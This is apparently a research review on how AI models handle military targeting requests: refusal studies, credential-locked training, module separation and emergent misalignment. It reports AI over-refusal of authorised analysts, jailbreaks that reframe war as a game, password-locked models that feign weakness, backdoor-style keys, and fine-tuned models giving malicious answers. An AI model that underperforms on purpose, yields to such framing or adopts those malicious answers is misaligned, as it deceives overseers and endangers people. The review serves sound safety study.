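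This is the most worrying of the three results for an authorized analyst, because removing the refusals from a model like GPT-6.1 Sol could lead it to return a list that includes a school instead of an empty list. But all 32 trials concern one place, which the researchers chose because of what happened there, and the numbers could be quite different for another town.

Vals AI says it did not measure how accurately the models pick targets, whether their choices comply with the law of armed conflict, or how they perform in real US military work. It also did not ask them to decide on strikes, which models typically refuse to do. EconoTimes reports from the study that general models are too slow and need too much computing power to steer a drone in flight. The more immediate danger is that someone uses them to label a large stock of battlefield footage and trains a smaller targeting system on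 the labels. The harm would then come from the number of requests wrongly allowed, since each one is worth little by itself.

### What an unauthorized user would gain

The harm from wrongly helping an unauthorized user depends on how good the help is. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) provides some measurements of what models can do for such a user. The company tested its own models and some open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards.

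The first group of tests was about finding people. In one, a model read invented social media posts from two fictional protest movements and worked out which accounts belonged to the same person. A typical case contained 37,000 words, which would take a human analyst about two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview, the best performer, finished its full assessment in about 11 minutes. Anthropic admits that the invented posts were repetitive and not very natural, so the speed result is more reliable than the accuracy result.

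In another test, models guessed where 6,000 real photographs were taken. Half of Mythos Preview's guesses were within 37 km of the right place, and nearly a quarter were within 1 km. Anthropic compared the models' results with published results from GeoGuessr, an online game in which people guess locations from street-level images. The median error was 151 km for the top 0.01% of players and 1,714 km for players in the middling Gold Division. The comparison is loose because the players saw different pictures and could look around in them, while the models got a single fixed photo for each guess.

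Models also tried to find the home areas of 1,697 anonymized Twitter users from a week of their posts. The median error was about 20 km for the best models, compared with 727 km for always guessing New York. For 135 of the users, or 8%, at least one of the six models guessed within 1 km of home. Most of the 135 had mentioned a specific place near home, and Anthropic attributes 23 of the hits mainly to luck. An 8% success rate would be poor for finding one particular person, but it could give a government with a list of 10,000 dissidents several hundred addresses, or at least the right streets.

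The second group of tests covered weapons software. Models wrote code to fly a simulated drone into a vehicle, to drop a weight on a target, and to reach a destination when satellite navigation was unreliable. They did well on easy versions and badly on hard ones. Claude Opus 5's code hit a parked, brightly colored car in 80% of launches and a moving one in 47%, but in only 8% when the car's color was hard to see. No model could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys. With a slowly moving target, Opus 5 dropped the weight within 5 meters, roughly the lethal radius of a grenade, on 76% of flights. That fell to 28% when the target weaved in gusty wind, and no other model got above 7%.

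Anthropic regards these results as a lower bound, because the models worked without the internet or a human partner, and a weapons builder would have both. This is reasonable for the software but less clear for a working weapon, since the simulated camera images were far simpler than real ones and, as Anthropic itself says, nothing replaces testing on hardware. The builder also needs parts and explosives. The tests didn't compare people who had a model with people who didn't, so they don't show how much a false permission adds to what someone could already do. Anthropic cites the results in arguing that democracies should keep their lead in AI chips, so it has some interest in making them look serious, but it also reports having caught real users doing this kind of work with Claude.

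The value of a refusal depends on what else the user could turn to. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, shows how much this varies by task:

| Task | Best Claude model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a photograph (median error) | 37 km | 385 km |
| Finding a home area from posts (median error) | 20.1 km | 26.4 km |
| Hitting a parked, brightly colored car (simulated) | 80% | 15% |
| Hitting a moving car (simulated) | 47% | 1.6% |

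Someone whom Claude refuses to help with locating people from their posts can download Kimi K3 and lose only about 6 km of accuracy. Such a refusal therefore protects the public very little, yet it hinders an authorized analyst about as much as ever. Refusing to write code to hit a moving vehicle protects the public more, because Kimi K3 barely works for that task. On these figures, developers should be stricter about guidance software than about locating people from their posts. The gap will probably close, as Anthropic expects, and the argument for strictness about guidance software will then weaken too.

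### Wording and authority

The two refusal studies don't show that models became far more permissive between March and November, because GPT-5.2's 4% and Opus 5.5's 71% measure different things. FitzGerald and colleagues counted written questions that got an answer, out of a set designed to provoke refusals. Vals AI counted images in which a model marked at least one thing, and a model can mark nothing because it refuses or because it sees no target. Vals AI also tested newer models. Even for one model, a false refusal rate from the first study can't meaningfully be added to a false permission rate from the second, because the requests were different. A proper comparison would send identical requests from authorized and unauthorized users, which neither company set out to do.

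In all of the studies, the models' responses changed a great deal even when the user's authority stayed the same. GPT-4.1 answered 12.5% of the veterans' questions and 47.3% of the variations that other models wrote on them. Some of that gap may be because the variations were milder in substance as well as in tone, since the researchers had asked for questions that differed materially from the originals. Grok 4.1 Fast offers a cleaner comparison because the questions were identical. It answered 58.1% of the veterans' questions with its reasoning switched off and 16.6% with it switched on, a difference that a soldier would have no way of anticipating.

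The game is the clearest case. Someone who says a task is for a game is claiming that nobody will get hurt, not that they are authorized, and if the claim were true, helping would be fine. Game developers do need software that can find soldiers in a picture, and refusing them all would be another kind of false refusal. The models' reaction is therefore understandable, but in the survey they accepted the claim even after seeing the bodies, and they have no means of checking it.

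A model that refuses military requests but accepts the same requests when they are described as a game can do worse than one that ignores what users say. Suppose that soldiers describe their task honestly and everyone else calls it a game. On Vals AI's drone images, GPT-6 Astra would then mark targets for about 6% of the soldiers and 92% of the others. Its rates of false refusals (about 94%) and false permissions (92%) would add up to 186%, whereas those of a model that ignored the descriptions would add up to 100%. This calculation is crude, because some images may have had nothing in them worth marking and soldiers can also lie. But if the army taught all its analysts to lie to the model by calling the war a game, false refusals would fall to 8% and false permissions would stay at 92%, which is only as good as guessing.

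According to EconoTimes, Anthropic told TechCrunch that Vals AI's examples broke its rules and that it was developing further safeguards, and OpenAI said it was working on alignment updates that cover drones. Training a model to ignore claims that a request is for a game should bring Astra's 92% back down towards 6%. But the rate would fall for everyone, including soldiers with lawful targets and game developers who are telling the truth. To help either group without also helping a stranger who lies about being one of them, the model needs evidence that the stranger can't supply just by typing it.

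## Training one model to respond to a credential

Conditional training relies on the fact that a stranger can lie to a model, for example by calling a real war a game, but can't type a password they have never seen. Researchers have tried it with secret keys, permission labels and written policies. Others have tried to keep restricted knowledge in a part of the network that an operator can switch off for public users.

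### A secret key in the system prompt

In SudoLM, the simplest of these methods, Liu and colleagues used a secret key of ten random tokens. The key works like the trigger for a backdoor, which is behavior trained into a model that appears only when the trigger is present. Here, however, the developer adds the backdoor openly and for a good purpose.

In the main experiment, the restricted subject was medicine. The researchers took about 7,320 exchanges from an online forum where patients ask doctors questions, and paired a detailed answer to each question with a refusal. They marked the detailed answer as preferred when the key was present and the refusal as preferred when it was missing. For questions on other subjects, they always marked the detailed answer as preferred.

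The training method is direct preference optimization (DPO), a kind of preference training. For a request x with key k, a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, it minimizes

loss = −log σ( β log [p(w | k, x) / p₀(w | k, x)] − β log [p(l | k, x) / p₀(l | k, x)] )

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and p₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives it. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. The loss falls when w becomes more likely than it was at the start and l becomes less likely. The key starts out meaningless, and the model learns to respond to it because it is the only difference between the examples in which the detailed answer wins and those in which the refusal wins.

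The researchers trained three of Meta's open-weight Llama models and held back a fifth of the medical questions for testing. When given the key, the Llama 3 version gave slightly better medical answers than a model trained on the same subject without a lock (92.5 against 91.8, graded by GPT-4). Its general abilities barely changed.

A second experiment was harder. The models first memorized facts about 200 invented authors, and the key then protected 20 of them. A model now had to tell one fictitious novelist from another, where before it only had to tell medicine from everything else. Its accuracy still looks high, but 3,600 of the 4,400 test cases concerned unprotected authors, so a model that ignored the key and answered everything would have scored 90.9%. The published precision and recall scores imply a more useful figure, the share of restricted questions that each model answered without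 the key:

| Model | Medicine: accuracy | Medicine: answered without key | Authors: accuracy | Authors: answered without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 99.7% | about 0.8% | 96.1% | about 17% |
| Llama 2 13B | 100% | 0% | 98.1% | about 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.8% | about 0.5% | 94.8% | about 11% |

Two of the three models disclosed more than a tenth of the protected facts to people without a key. Conditional training seems to work best when the restricted subject is easy to recognize. Military work often resembles the second experiment, since a list of a district's most important bridges could be used to plan an air strike or a repair budget.

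Liu and colleagues also tried 30 wrong keys of various lengths, and the models refused every restricted question in both experiments. This is hard to reconcile with the leaks in the table, unless a string of gibberish itself makes a refusal more likely. The key's position also mattered. In one example, the key was in the user's message instead of the system prompt, and the model tried to translate it.

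### Four training cases

Suppose an army is training a model for its analysts. A credential may be valid or missing, and a request may be restricted or ordinary, which makes four cases:

| | Restricted: "Rank the likely military objectives in this district" | Ordinary: "Summarize this weather report" |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid credential** | Give the list | Summarize |
| **Missing credential** | Refuse | Summarize |

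The intended rule is to help unless the request is restricted and the credential is missing. If the training data covers all four cases, no rule that looks only at the request or only at the credential will fit. If the developer leaves a case out, a simpler rule may fit the other three, and nothing in the data tells the model that it is wrong:

| Case left out | Simpler rule that fits the other three | Result |
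|---|---|---|
| Valid credential, restricted request | Refuse all restricted requests | The analyst gets no list |
| Missing credential, restricted request | Help with everything | A stranger gets the list |
| Missing credential, ordinary request | Help only people with a credential | A stranger can't get a weather report summarized |
| Valid credential, ordinary request | None | Probably no harm |

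In the last row, the only other rule that fits is to help when the credential and the restriction are both present or both absent. An analyst with a valid login would then get the target list but not the weather summary. A model is unlikely to learn this rule, because it would have to lose its general tendency to answer harmless questions. SudoLM offers some support for this, because the ordinary questions in its published training objective come without the key, yet the finished models did about as well on general tests with the key as without it.

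A model whose earlier training taught it to refuse to rank targets might keep refusing people without the credential, even if the army forgot to include their requests in the new training. Relying on this would be unwise, because fine-tuning can gradually undo those earlier refusals.

An overall accuracy score can hide these mistakes. If the army tests 1,000 examples of each of the four cases, a model that helps everyone gets 3,000 of the 4,000 right, and so does a model that refuses all restricted requests. Both are 75% accurate, but the first helps unauthorized users with restricted work and the second refuses to help authorized analysts with it. Developers should therefore report accuracy separately for each case.

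The grid also needs more cases for real use. The examples with a "missing" credential have to include credentials that are wrong, expired or meant for another job. Some requests, such as help with a massacre, are off limits to everyone. In SudoLM's training data, every example with a valid credential ends in a full answer, so the data also fits the rule "help with anything when there is a credential". The army would need to add examples in which the model refuses off-limits requests from an analyst with a valid credential.

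### Comparing permissions before answering

SudoLM divides people into those with the key and those without it, but most organizations need finer divisions. *Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) replaced the key with permission labels and trained models to compare the labels in writing before each answer.

Each user has a set of labels, C_u. The question, any documents that the system retrieves and any software tools that the model needs also have labels, and together these make up the required set, C_req. The model should answer only if

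C_req ⊆ C_u

which means that the user holds every label that the task requires. If the analyst holds "imagery" and "supply" but the ranked list requires "imagery" and "targeting", the model should refuse, even though the analyst's account is genuine.

When someone sends a request, the application puts the user's labels into the system prompt, where the user can't edit them. The model writes out which permission the request needs, which permissions the user has, and whether they match, and then answers or refuses. To teach this, the researchers took ordinary question-and-answer data and made several versions of each example with different user labels. A version ended in an answer if the labels covered the task, and in a refusal if the user had the wrong labels or only a "public" label. The models learned by imitating these examples.

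The described training leaves out one of the four cases, in which a member of the public asks for something harmless, such as a soup recipe. Every example with a public user ends in a refusal, so nothing teaches the model to answer such a request. This may not matter to an army that labels all its information, but it would certainly matter to a company with a public chatbot.

Li and colleagues trained three small models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters (another word for weights), on five datasets. The models refused close to 100% of unauthorized requests. Compared with the same kind of training without access control, accuracy for authorized users fell by at most 2.2 percentage points on the datasets with three or five labels, and by about 2 to 10 points on those with 57 or more. Questions are presumably harder to sort when there are many similar categories, and each mistake can lead to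 a false refusal.

The researchers then attacked the models, using questions about biological, chemical and cyber hazards. Some attacks dictated how the answer should begin or what style it should have. Others used persuasion, such as invented endorsements from experts, or had a second model rewrite the request repeatedly. When the user held the wrong label, no attack succeeded on more than 0.27% of questions, or two out of 732. When the user had only the public label, the two larger models refused just as consistently, but the smallest answered up to 9% of questions under attack and 6.5% with no attack. These counts are approximate, because the researchers treated any response containing "Sorry" as a refusal and any other response as a success for the attacker.

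They also compared Chain-of-Authorization with "SudoLM", which did far worse. Its version of Llama answered 79% of the questions from users with the wrong label, without any attack. But this "SudoLM" used permission labels in place of the secret key that Liu and colleagues had designed. It also had a learning rate (the size of each training step) half as large as one at which Chain-of-Authorization had failed to learn. DPO usually needs smaller steps, so the choice may have been reasonable, but the comparison provides very little evidence about secret keys. The smallest "SudoLM" model refused about 96% of questions from users with only the public label but answered every question from users with the wrong non-public label. It had apparently learned to accept any non-public label.

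The written comparison seems to influence whether the model answers or refuses. Just before a trained model began writing it, the model's internal activity looked much the same for authorized and unauthorized requests, but by the end the two had separated. When the researchers inserted a false statement into any step for an authorized user, such as a claim that the permissions didn't match, refusals rose from 0% to 100%. If the model relies on whatever is written in those steps, an attacker who could insert a false match might get an answer. The reported test only checked whether false statements could cause refusals.

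A more basic weakness is that the condition is exact, but one of its inputs is a guess. Software can label users, documents and tools, but when the answer comes from the model's own knowledge, the model has to decide which permission the question needs. If an unauthorized user disguises a request for targets as a question about road maintenance, the model may give the question the wrong label, compare the labels correctly, and answer.

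### A written policy instead of a key

A label covers a whole subject, but the right answer often depends on details within it. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, trained models to follow a written safety policy in the system prompt. One policy, for a video game company, allows blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. An army could write a policy that lets the model rank military objectives, requires it to point out any school near them, and forbids it to list the homes of named people.

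To produce training data, the researchers sorted risky content into eight categories, such as violence and violations of privacy. A policy could allow any of the 256 possible combinations of these categories, and ten templates turned the combinations into 2,560 written policies. The researchers paired each training request with four kinds of policy: those that allowed no risky content, those that allowed only some of the risks in the request, those that allowed all of them and more, and those that overlapped with them only partly or not at all. The training data therefore included the same request under policies that permitted it and policies that didn't, much as in the army's grid.

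Other models then wrote several responses to each request. A response earned a small penalty for each allowed risk it contained, a medium penalty if it failed to address the request, and a large penalty for each forbidden risk. Under this scoring, a helpful answer that stays within the policy beats a refusal, and a refusal beats an answer that breaks the policy. The scores produced 122,000 pairs of better and worse responses. The model first learned to imitate the better ones, and DPO followed. Results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

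| Version | Helpful and within policy | Helpful but breaks policy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, given the policy and five examples | 28.6% | 1.8% |
| After imitation only | 47.5% | 17.2% |
| After imitation and DPO | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| Fully trained, on policies with unfamiliar risk categories | 42.8% | 8.0% |

Imitation alone made the model generally more willing to help, even where the policy required refusal. It learned to withhold help mainly in the second stage, which paired bad answers with good ones. The last row matters for military use because weapons were one of the three categories the researchers kept out of the training data. The model could apply a policy to an unfamiliar category, but less well than to one it had trained on.

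Zhang and colleagues count this as a large improvement. Their overall score, which rose from 0.217 to 0.408, adds points for help within the policy and subtracts them at the same rate for help that breaks it. A heavier penalty for false permissions can reverse the result. If one false permission does ten times the harm of one false refusal, as in the first section, the original model gets 28.6 − 18 = 10.6 points per 100 requests and the trained model gets 52 − 52 = 0. The trained model comes out ahead only if a false permission counts for less than about seven times as much as a helpful answer. That is probably true for a games company but may well not be for a targeting assistant.

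Human raters also checked the model on 200 prompts that specialists wrote for five realistic policies. It was helpful and within policy on 77% of the prompts and broke the policy on 8%. It did worst on requests that the policy allowed only in part. Many military requests would be like this, such as a request to rank every large building in a town where some are barracks and others are hospitals.

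A policy doesn't prove that a user is authorized, because anyone who can write the system prompt can write a permissive policy, and the model will tend to follow it. The researchers therefore propose that the developer review each policy and then give the customer access only to a version of the service with that policy fixed. Ordinary users would have no access to the adjustable model. The protection therefore comes from the review and from control over the system prompt, while the training only ensures that the model follows the approved policy.

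### What later training does to the lock

In all three methods the restricted knowledge stays in the weights, and training adds a condition on its use. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) tests how firmly such a condition holds. The researchers built models with hidden abilities to learn whether safety evaluators could uncover them.

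A password-locked model gives good answers when the prompt contains the password. Without it, the model imitates a much weaker one. It writes bad code or gets its mathematics wrong instead of refusing, so a user might never suspect that it could do better. Researchers have created such models for programming, mathematics, criticism of code and multiple-choice exams. The locks mostly worked, which shows that a model can learn to make its apparent competence, and not just its willingness to answer, depend on a string of text.

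But fine-tuning the models on good answers, without using the password, usually restored most of the hidden ability. Very few examples were enough when the task called for long answers. Training on one subject often unlocked others too, even when each had its own password. When the researchers had no good answers to train on and could only reward correct ones, the ability returned less reliably. In a small-scale test, locks that had been in place since the start of training could also be undone, but this took two to four times as much data.

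This risk comes from people who have the model's weights or can fine-tune it through a service, not from people who can only send it messages. An army that fine-tunes a locked model on its best analysts' target lists may accidentally unlock it for everyone on its network. Fine-tuning on subjects the lock didn't cover was much less effective at unlocking the model, so routine adjustments may be safer. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to build locks that resist attack, and a developer who tried might do somewhat better.

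### Keeping restricted knowledge in separate parameters

A lock would be harder to undo if the public version of the model didn't contain the restricted knowledge. Developers can filter that knowledge out of the training data, but then they need a full training run to make a separate model for each group of users. They can instead steer the knowledge into one part of the network during training, so that the operator can remove that part for some users and keep it for others.

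The idea comes from *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024). After each batch of training data, an algorithm uses the gradient to calculate how each weight should change to reduce the model's errors. Gradient routing multiplies these changes by a mask, which is usually 1 for the weights that may learn from that data and 0 for the rest. If text about viruses can change only one region of the network, knowledge of viruses should collect there. Deleting that region afterwards (ablation) should then remove the knowledge.

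The method has a side effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In one experiment they routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of a model's internal state, and related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" ended up there too. Once part of a model begins to specialize, it seems to attract similar material that nobody has labeled. This is useful because developers cannot label everything dangerous in trillions of words.

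Their largest test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and 20 terms related to virology. Deleting the region at first harmed the model's predictions on ordinary text as much as on virology text. After a little retraining, its prediction error was 0.032 above the original level on ordinary text and 0.182 above it on virology text, even though the researchers had also retrained it on two virology documents. The difference is modest, and the model was far too small to help anyone make a weapon.

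Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method. Text labeled "restricted" changes only the reserved weights. Some of the text labeled "ordinary" passes through the network with those weights set to zero, so that the model learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole network as usual. They applied this to a small model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the restricted subject. Restoring the knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology-related retraining, compared with 13 million for a method that suppresses knowledge after training. Their method slowed the learning of everything else by about 5% to 6%.

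The deletion removes the restricted knowledge from the model, so a single training run gives the developer one version for vetted users and one for everyone else. Labeling errors did little damage. In a separate test, the restricted subject was Spanish, and 144 million tokens of Spanish carried no label. The public version learned only as much from them as an ordinary model would learn from about one million.

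*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended this from two versions to many. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer of the network for each restricted subject. Text on a subject always trains that subject's module and only sometimes trains the shared core. When the model is in use, the operator switches on the modules that a user is entitled to. Four modules allow 16 combinations, so a virologist could have access to virology without cybersecurity.

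The researchers tested GRAM on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. With the restricted knowledge removed, the model retained about as little of it as models trained without the relevant data, and modest retraining brought back little more. Producing five such models by filtering the data would have taken five times as much computing power. When only half of the training data had labels, GRAM removed much more of the restricted knowledge than filtering did. The pattern held in models of up to 5 billion parameters, though the researchers trained the largest ones only once.

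A model can still predict text on a removed topic fairly well. Roland and colleagues measure this by finding how far through its training an ordinary model was when it predicted the same text equally well. In an early test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.61 on one removed topic, and a model trained on filtered data scored 0.65. Both therefore did about as well as an ordinary model nearly two-thirds of the way through its training, mainly because they had still learned English and how stories go. The score doesn't measure whether someone could use the model to carry out a dangerous task. The researchers also don't know how the separation would hold up under the later training that turns a base model into an assistant.

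A user can also paste the missing information into the conversation, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this. Some abilities also can't be separated cleanly. Virology has its own literature, which a developer can label, but the analyst's ranked list draws on geography, engineering and image interpretation. The public version needs all of these for harmless work, so there may be no separate targeting ability to remove. For the military case, this kind of training therefore seems more useful for protecting specialized knowledge, such as the design of a particular weapon, than for controlling who can have targets ranked.

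### A secret string and an outside check

A SudoLM key is practically impossible to guess, because Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token keys. The main weakness is that a key can be copied. Someone may forward it to a colleague, leave it in a log or post it online. The model checks only for the key and doesn't authenticate the user, so anyone who obtains a copy gets the same responses as an authorized analyst.

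A stolen key is also hard to cancel, because the model's response to it is part of the weights. Liu and colleagues list the fixed key as a limitation of their method. An army can disable an analyst's stolen login within minutes, but it has to retrain the model if its SudoLM key leaks. Until then, it must either withdraw the model or accept that strangers can use it. Giving every analyst a separate key would help trace a leak, but the model would have to learn thousands of keys and forget each one when its owner changed jobs.

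A model checks a key less reliably than ordinary software, which can compare two strings and get the right result every time. The model has learned to associate the key with certain answers, and that association can fail, as the experiment with the invented authors showed. Thirty wrong keys are too few to establish that no other wording would unlock those answers. Even if the model responded perfectly to the key, someone could get around the refusal in another way, because the restricted knowledge is still in the weights.

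A check outside the model avoids most of these problems. The server looks up the user's account, decides what the user may have, and passes on the decision in a form the user can't forge. All the methods above can work this way. The server might insert the SudoLM key after a successful login, fill in the permission labels, attach the approved policy or switch on a module. The analyst would then never see the key, and a thief would need access to the analyst's account. The model would still need conditional training, but keeping the string secret would matter much less.

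Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, built a version in which the user's text has no influence on the decision. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many small subnetworks, or experts. They froze an existing model and added a set of private experts to two of its layers. Software outside the model reads the user's permission from a trusted record and opens either the public experts or the private ones. If the record is missing or garbled, the user gets the public ones.

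The researchers tried 64 scenarios, including messages that imitated an administrator and batches that mixed authorized and unauthorized users. In the 96 cases where the system should have denied access, no private expert ran. A more conventional add-on, which was supposed to switch off for unauthorized users, still ran 1,225 times when access was denied in the same way, 0.04% as often as when access was allowed. The guarantee depends on the surrounding software, so anyone who can alter the permission record or the server can defeat it.

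The guarantee is also narrow, because Huang and Singh can show which weights took part in an answer but not that the public weights lack the restricted ability. They trained the private experts to use software tools, a harmless stand-in for restricted work. The private experts raised the success rate from 51% to 72% on one test and from 56% to 61% on another, and made no real difference on a third. If an army added private targeting experts to a model that could already rank targets, a stranger could not reach the new experts but could still use the public ones to rank targets, so the public part of the model would still need to refuse such requests.

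## What training for one permitted domain does to safety elsewhere

Training an army's model to rank targets could make it less safe elsewhere in two ways. It might become less likely to refuse harmful requests in general, and start helping with fraud or poisons. Its own conduct might also get worse, so that it deceives or endangers people who asked for nothing harmful.

Training can easily weaken a model's refusals, sometimes even when the training material is harmless. Broadly bad conduct has appeared mainly after training on answers that harm or mislead an unsuspecting user, and it largely disappears when the user in the training examples asks for the harmful thing and gives a good reason. That is encouraging for authorized work, but some of the bad conduct can persist in conversations that resemble the training, and a military model would have those conversations every day.

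### Harmless training can weaken refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that a small number of deliberately harmful examples could break a model's safety training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers, also weakened it. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model forgets what it learned earlier as it learns something new, and cites similar problems in models adapted to biomedicine, finance and law. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), as few as 100 harmless examples can severely damage a model's safety, and a filter for toxic training data won't catch them.

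A later analysis by Qi and colleagues suggests why so little is needed. Safety training often affects mainly the first few tokens of an answer. If a model refuses because it has learned to open with an apology, then training it to answer immediately could remove the refusal, even if the training data never mentions the dangerous subject. An army that fine-tunes its model only on supply reports might therefore weaken the model's refusals about poisons.

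The size of the effect varies widely. Rim and colleagues found in 2025 that harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by only about 6.5% in models of the standard design. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical fine-tunes with general models. It found that UltraMedical was consistently safer, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe, and the result for MedGemma depended on its size. The losses probably occur because training on clinical questions rewards a model for complying. UltraMedical shows that specialist training doesn't have to make a model less safe, but developers can't assume that a model with expertise in a field will be safe.

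Buyers may not know which kind of model they are getting. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reports about 2,700 tagged derivatives of just four small open models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, including cybersecurity models and models with their refusals removed. An organization that reuses such a model must decide whether to deploy, block or patch it, often with an incomplete account of how the supplier trained it.

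### How insecure code made a model malicious

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly in many other areas, which is called emergent misalignment. This differs from weak refusals, where a model does what bad users ask. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers containing security flaws that the users hadn't asked for and weren't told about. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

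The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight open-ended questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues had picked the eight questions afterwards because they showed interesting behavior.

The original experiment had several versions, and the differences between them matter more here than the exact rate:

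| Training data | Broad misalignment in the original tests |
|---|---|
| Insecure code that the user didn't ask for | Yes |
| Secure code, in answer to the same requests | No |
| The same insecure code, which the user requests for a legitimate purpose | No |
| Insecure code only when a trigger is present | Only with the trigger |

Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause the effect, so training on programming is not enough to produce it. When the examples gave a legitimate purpose for the flawed code, the model learned to write the same code but stayed well behaved on the standard questions, so the flaws alone don't explain the effect either. It seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant that wrote them.

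Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice about the same subjects caused no misalignment. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, perhaps because obvious mistakes can look like jokes.

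Other models are less susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models with two training runs each. They compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code, to exclude damage that any fine-tuning would cause. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both runs, and three others did in one. When asked to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust, the DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the one trained on insecure code wrote about tracking the person down with a gun.

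A separate 2025 study of open models by Dickson found misalignment rates well under 1%. This is less reassuring about the most capable models, because the two that Schreiber and Goldstein found consistently affected were among the largest, with more than 200 billion parameters each. Models that initially behaved better also deteriorated more. A developer therefore can't rule out the effect in a large model by testing a small one.

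### Whether removing refusals is enough

Schreiber and Goldstein open with the example of a defense ministry that fine-tunes a model to refuse less and ends up with one that deceives its users and sabotages systems. Their experiments don't test this example. They train a model to hide flaws in a customer's code, which is quite different from training it to answer a soldier's questions. Whether the example is realistic depends on what causes emergent misalignment.

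*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that training on insecure code erodes the alignment that a model learned earlier. If so, an army that trains a model to stop refusing could erode that alignment too. The finding that better-behaved models deteriorate more fits this account, but those models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues propose instead that the bad examples teach the model to play a malicious character, which then behaves badly on every subject. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many simpler features, and found a "toxic persona" feature that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down suppressed the misbehavior in the fine-tuned versions. When they rewarded reasoning models for wrong answers, the models sometimes wrote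 in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy". On this account, training on permitted military work should be safer as long as the examples don't suggest such a character.

OpenAI's "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o offers the best evidence on this question. OpenAI trained it without examples of refusals and rewarded it for answering every query. It is more permissive than a careful army would want, yet it showed no general misalignment. It scored 7% on the misalignment test because it behaved badly in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. After further training on incorrect advice, it became broadly misaligned, about as badly as the ordinary version did after the same training.

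This counts against the idea that removing refusals is enough to make a model malicious. It also shows how a model can do harm without malice, since a soldier in distress could use the same system that an analyst uses.

Permissive models may also be more likely to become misaligned during later training. After supervised fine-tuning on bad advice, the helpful-only and ordinary versions of GPT-4o were about equally misaligned. But when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers from o3-mini, a reasoning model, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one. An army that removes refusals and then trains the model with a badly designed scoring system would take a larger risk than one that changes only the refusals.

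### When the user gives a legitimate reason

In the harmless version of Betley and colleagues' experiment, the model learns to write flawed code for users who ask for it, who might explain that they need examples for a secure coding course. Betley and colleagues suggested that this caused no broad misalignment because the answers don't imply bad intentions. A helpful assistant would write flawed code for a teacher, while giving it to a customer without warning would imply malice or carelessness.

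This is the closest of these experiments to training on authorized harm. An analyst who receives a list of military objectives has asked for it and has a reason to want it, so writing the list doesn't suggest malice. To get the same protection, the training examples should state who is asking, what permission they have and what the list is for. If an army trains the model only on the requests and target lists, without that context, the model may learn that it helps anyone attack anything.

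The comparison isn't exact, because the flawed code harms nobody when a teacher uses it in class, while a target list can lead to the deaths of people who never agreed to the risk. The fictional analyst's permission explains why the model would list an ammunition depot, but not why it would list a working ambulance. Careless targeting examples could therefore still suggest a malicious character, which is another reason for an army to remove such mistakes from its training data.

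The protection was also incomplete. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on the same data seven times and confirmed that it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. They then surrounded each question with remarks like those in the training data, saying that the user was preparing a class and had only legitimate purposes. The share of misaligned answers rose to 7.1%. In one example, the model answered a plain question about gender roles sensibly, but when the remarks were added, it wrote that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the remarks.

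GPT-4o was much less affected, at 0.3% with the same remarks. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites Dickson's finding that models trained with the legitimate reason were less misaligned than those trained without it, but still significantly more misaligned than untrained ones. In its own experiments, neither kind of training data consistently produced more misalignment than the other. A good reason in the training data therefore seems to reduce the risk, by an amount that varies from model to model.

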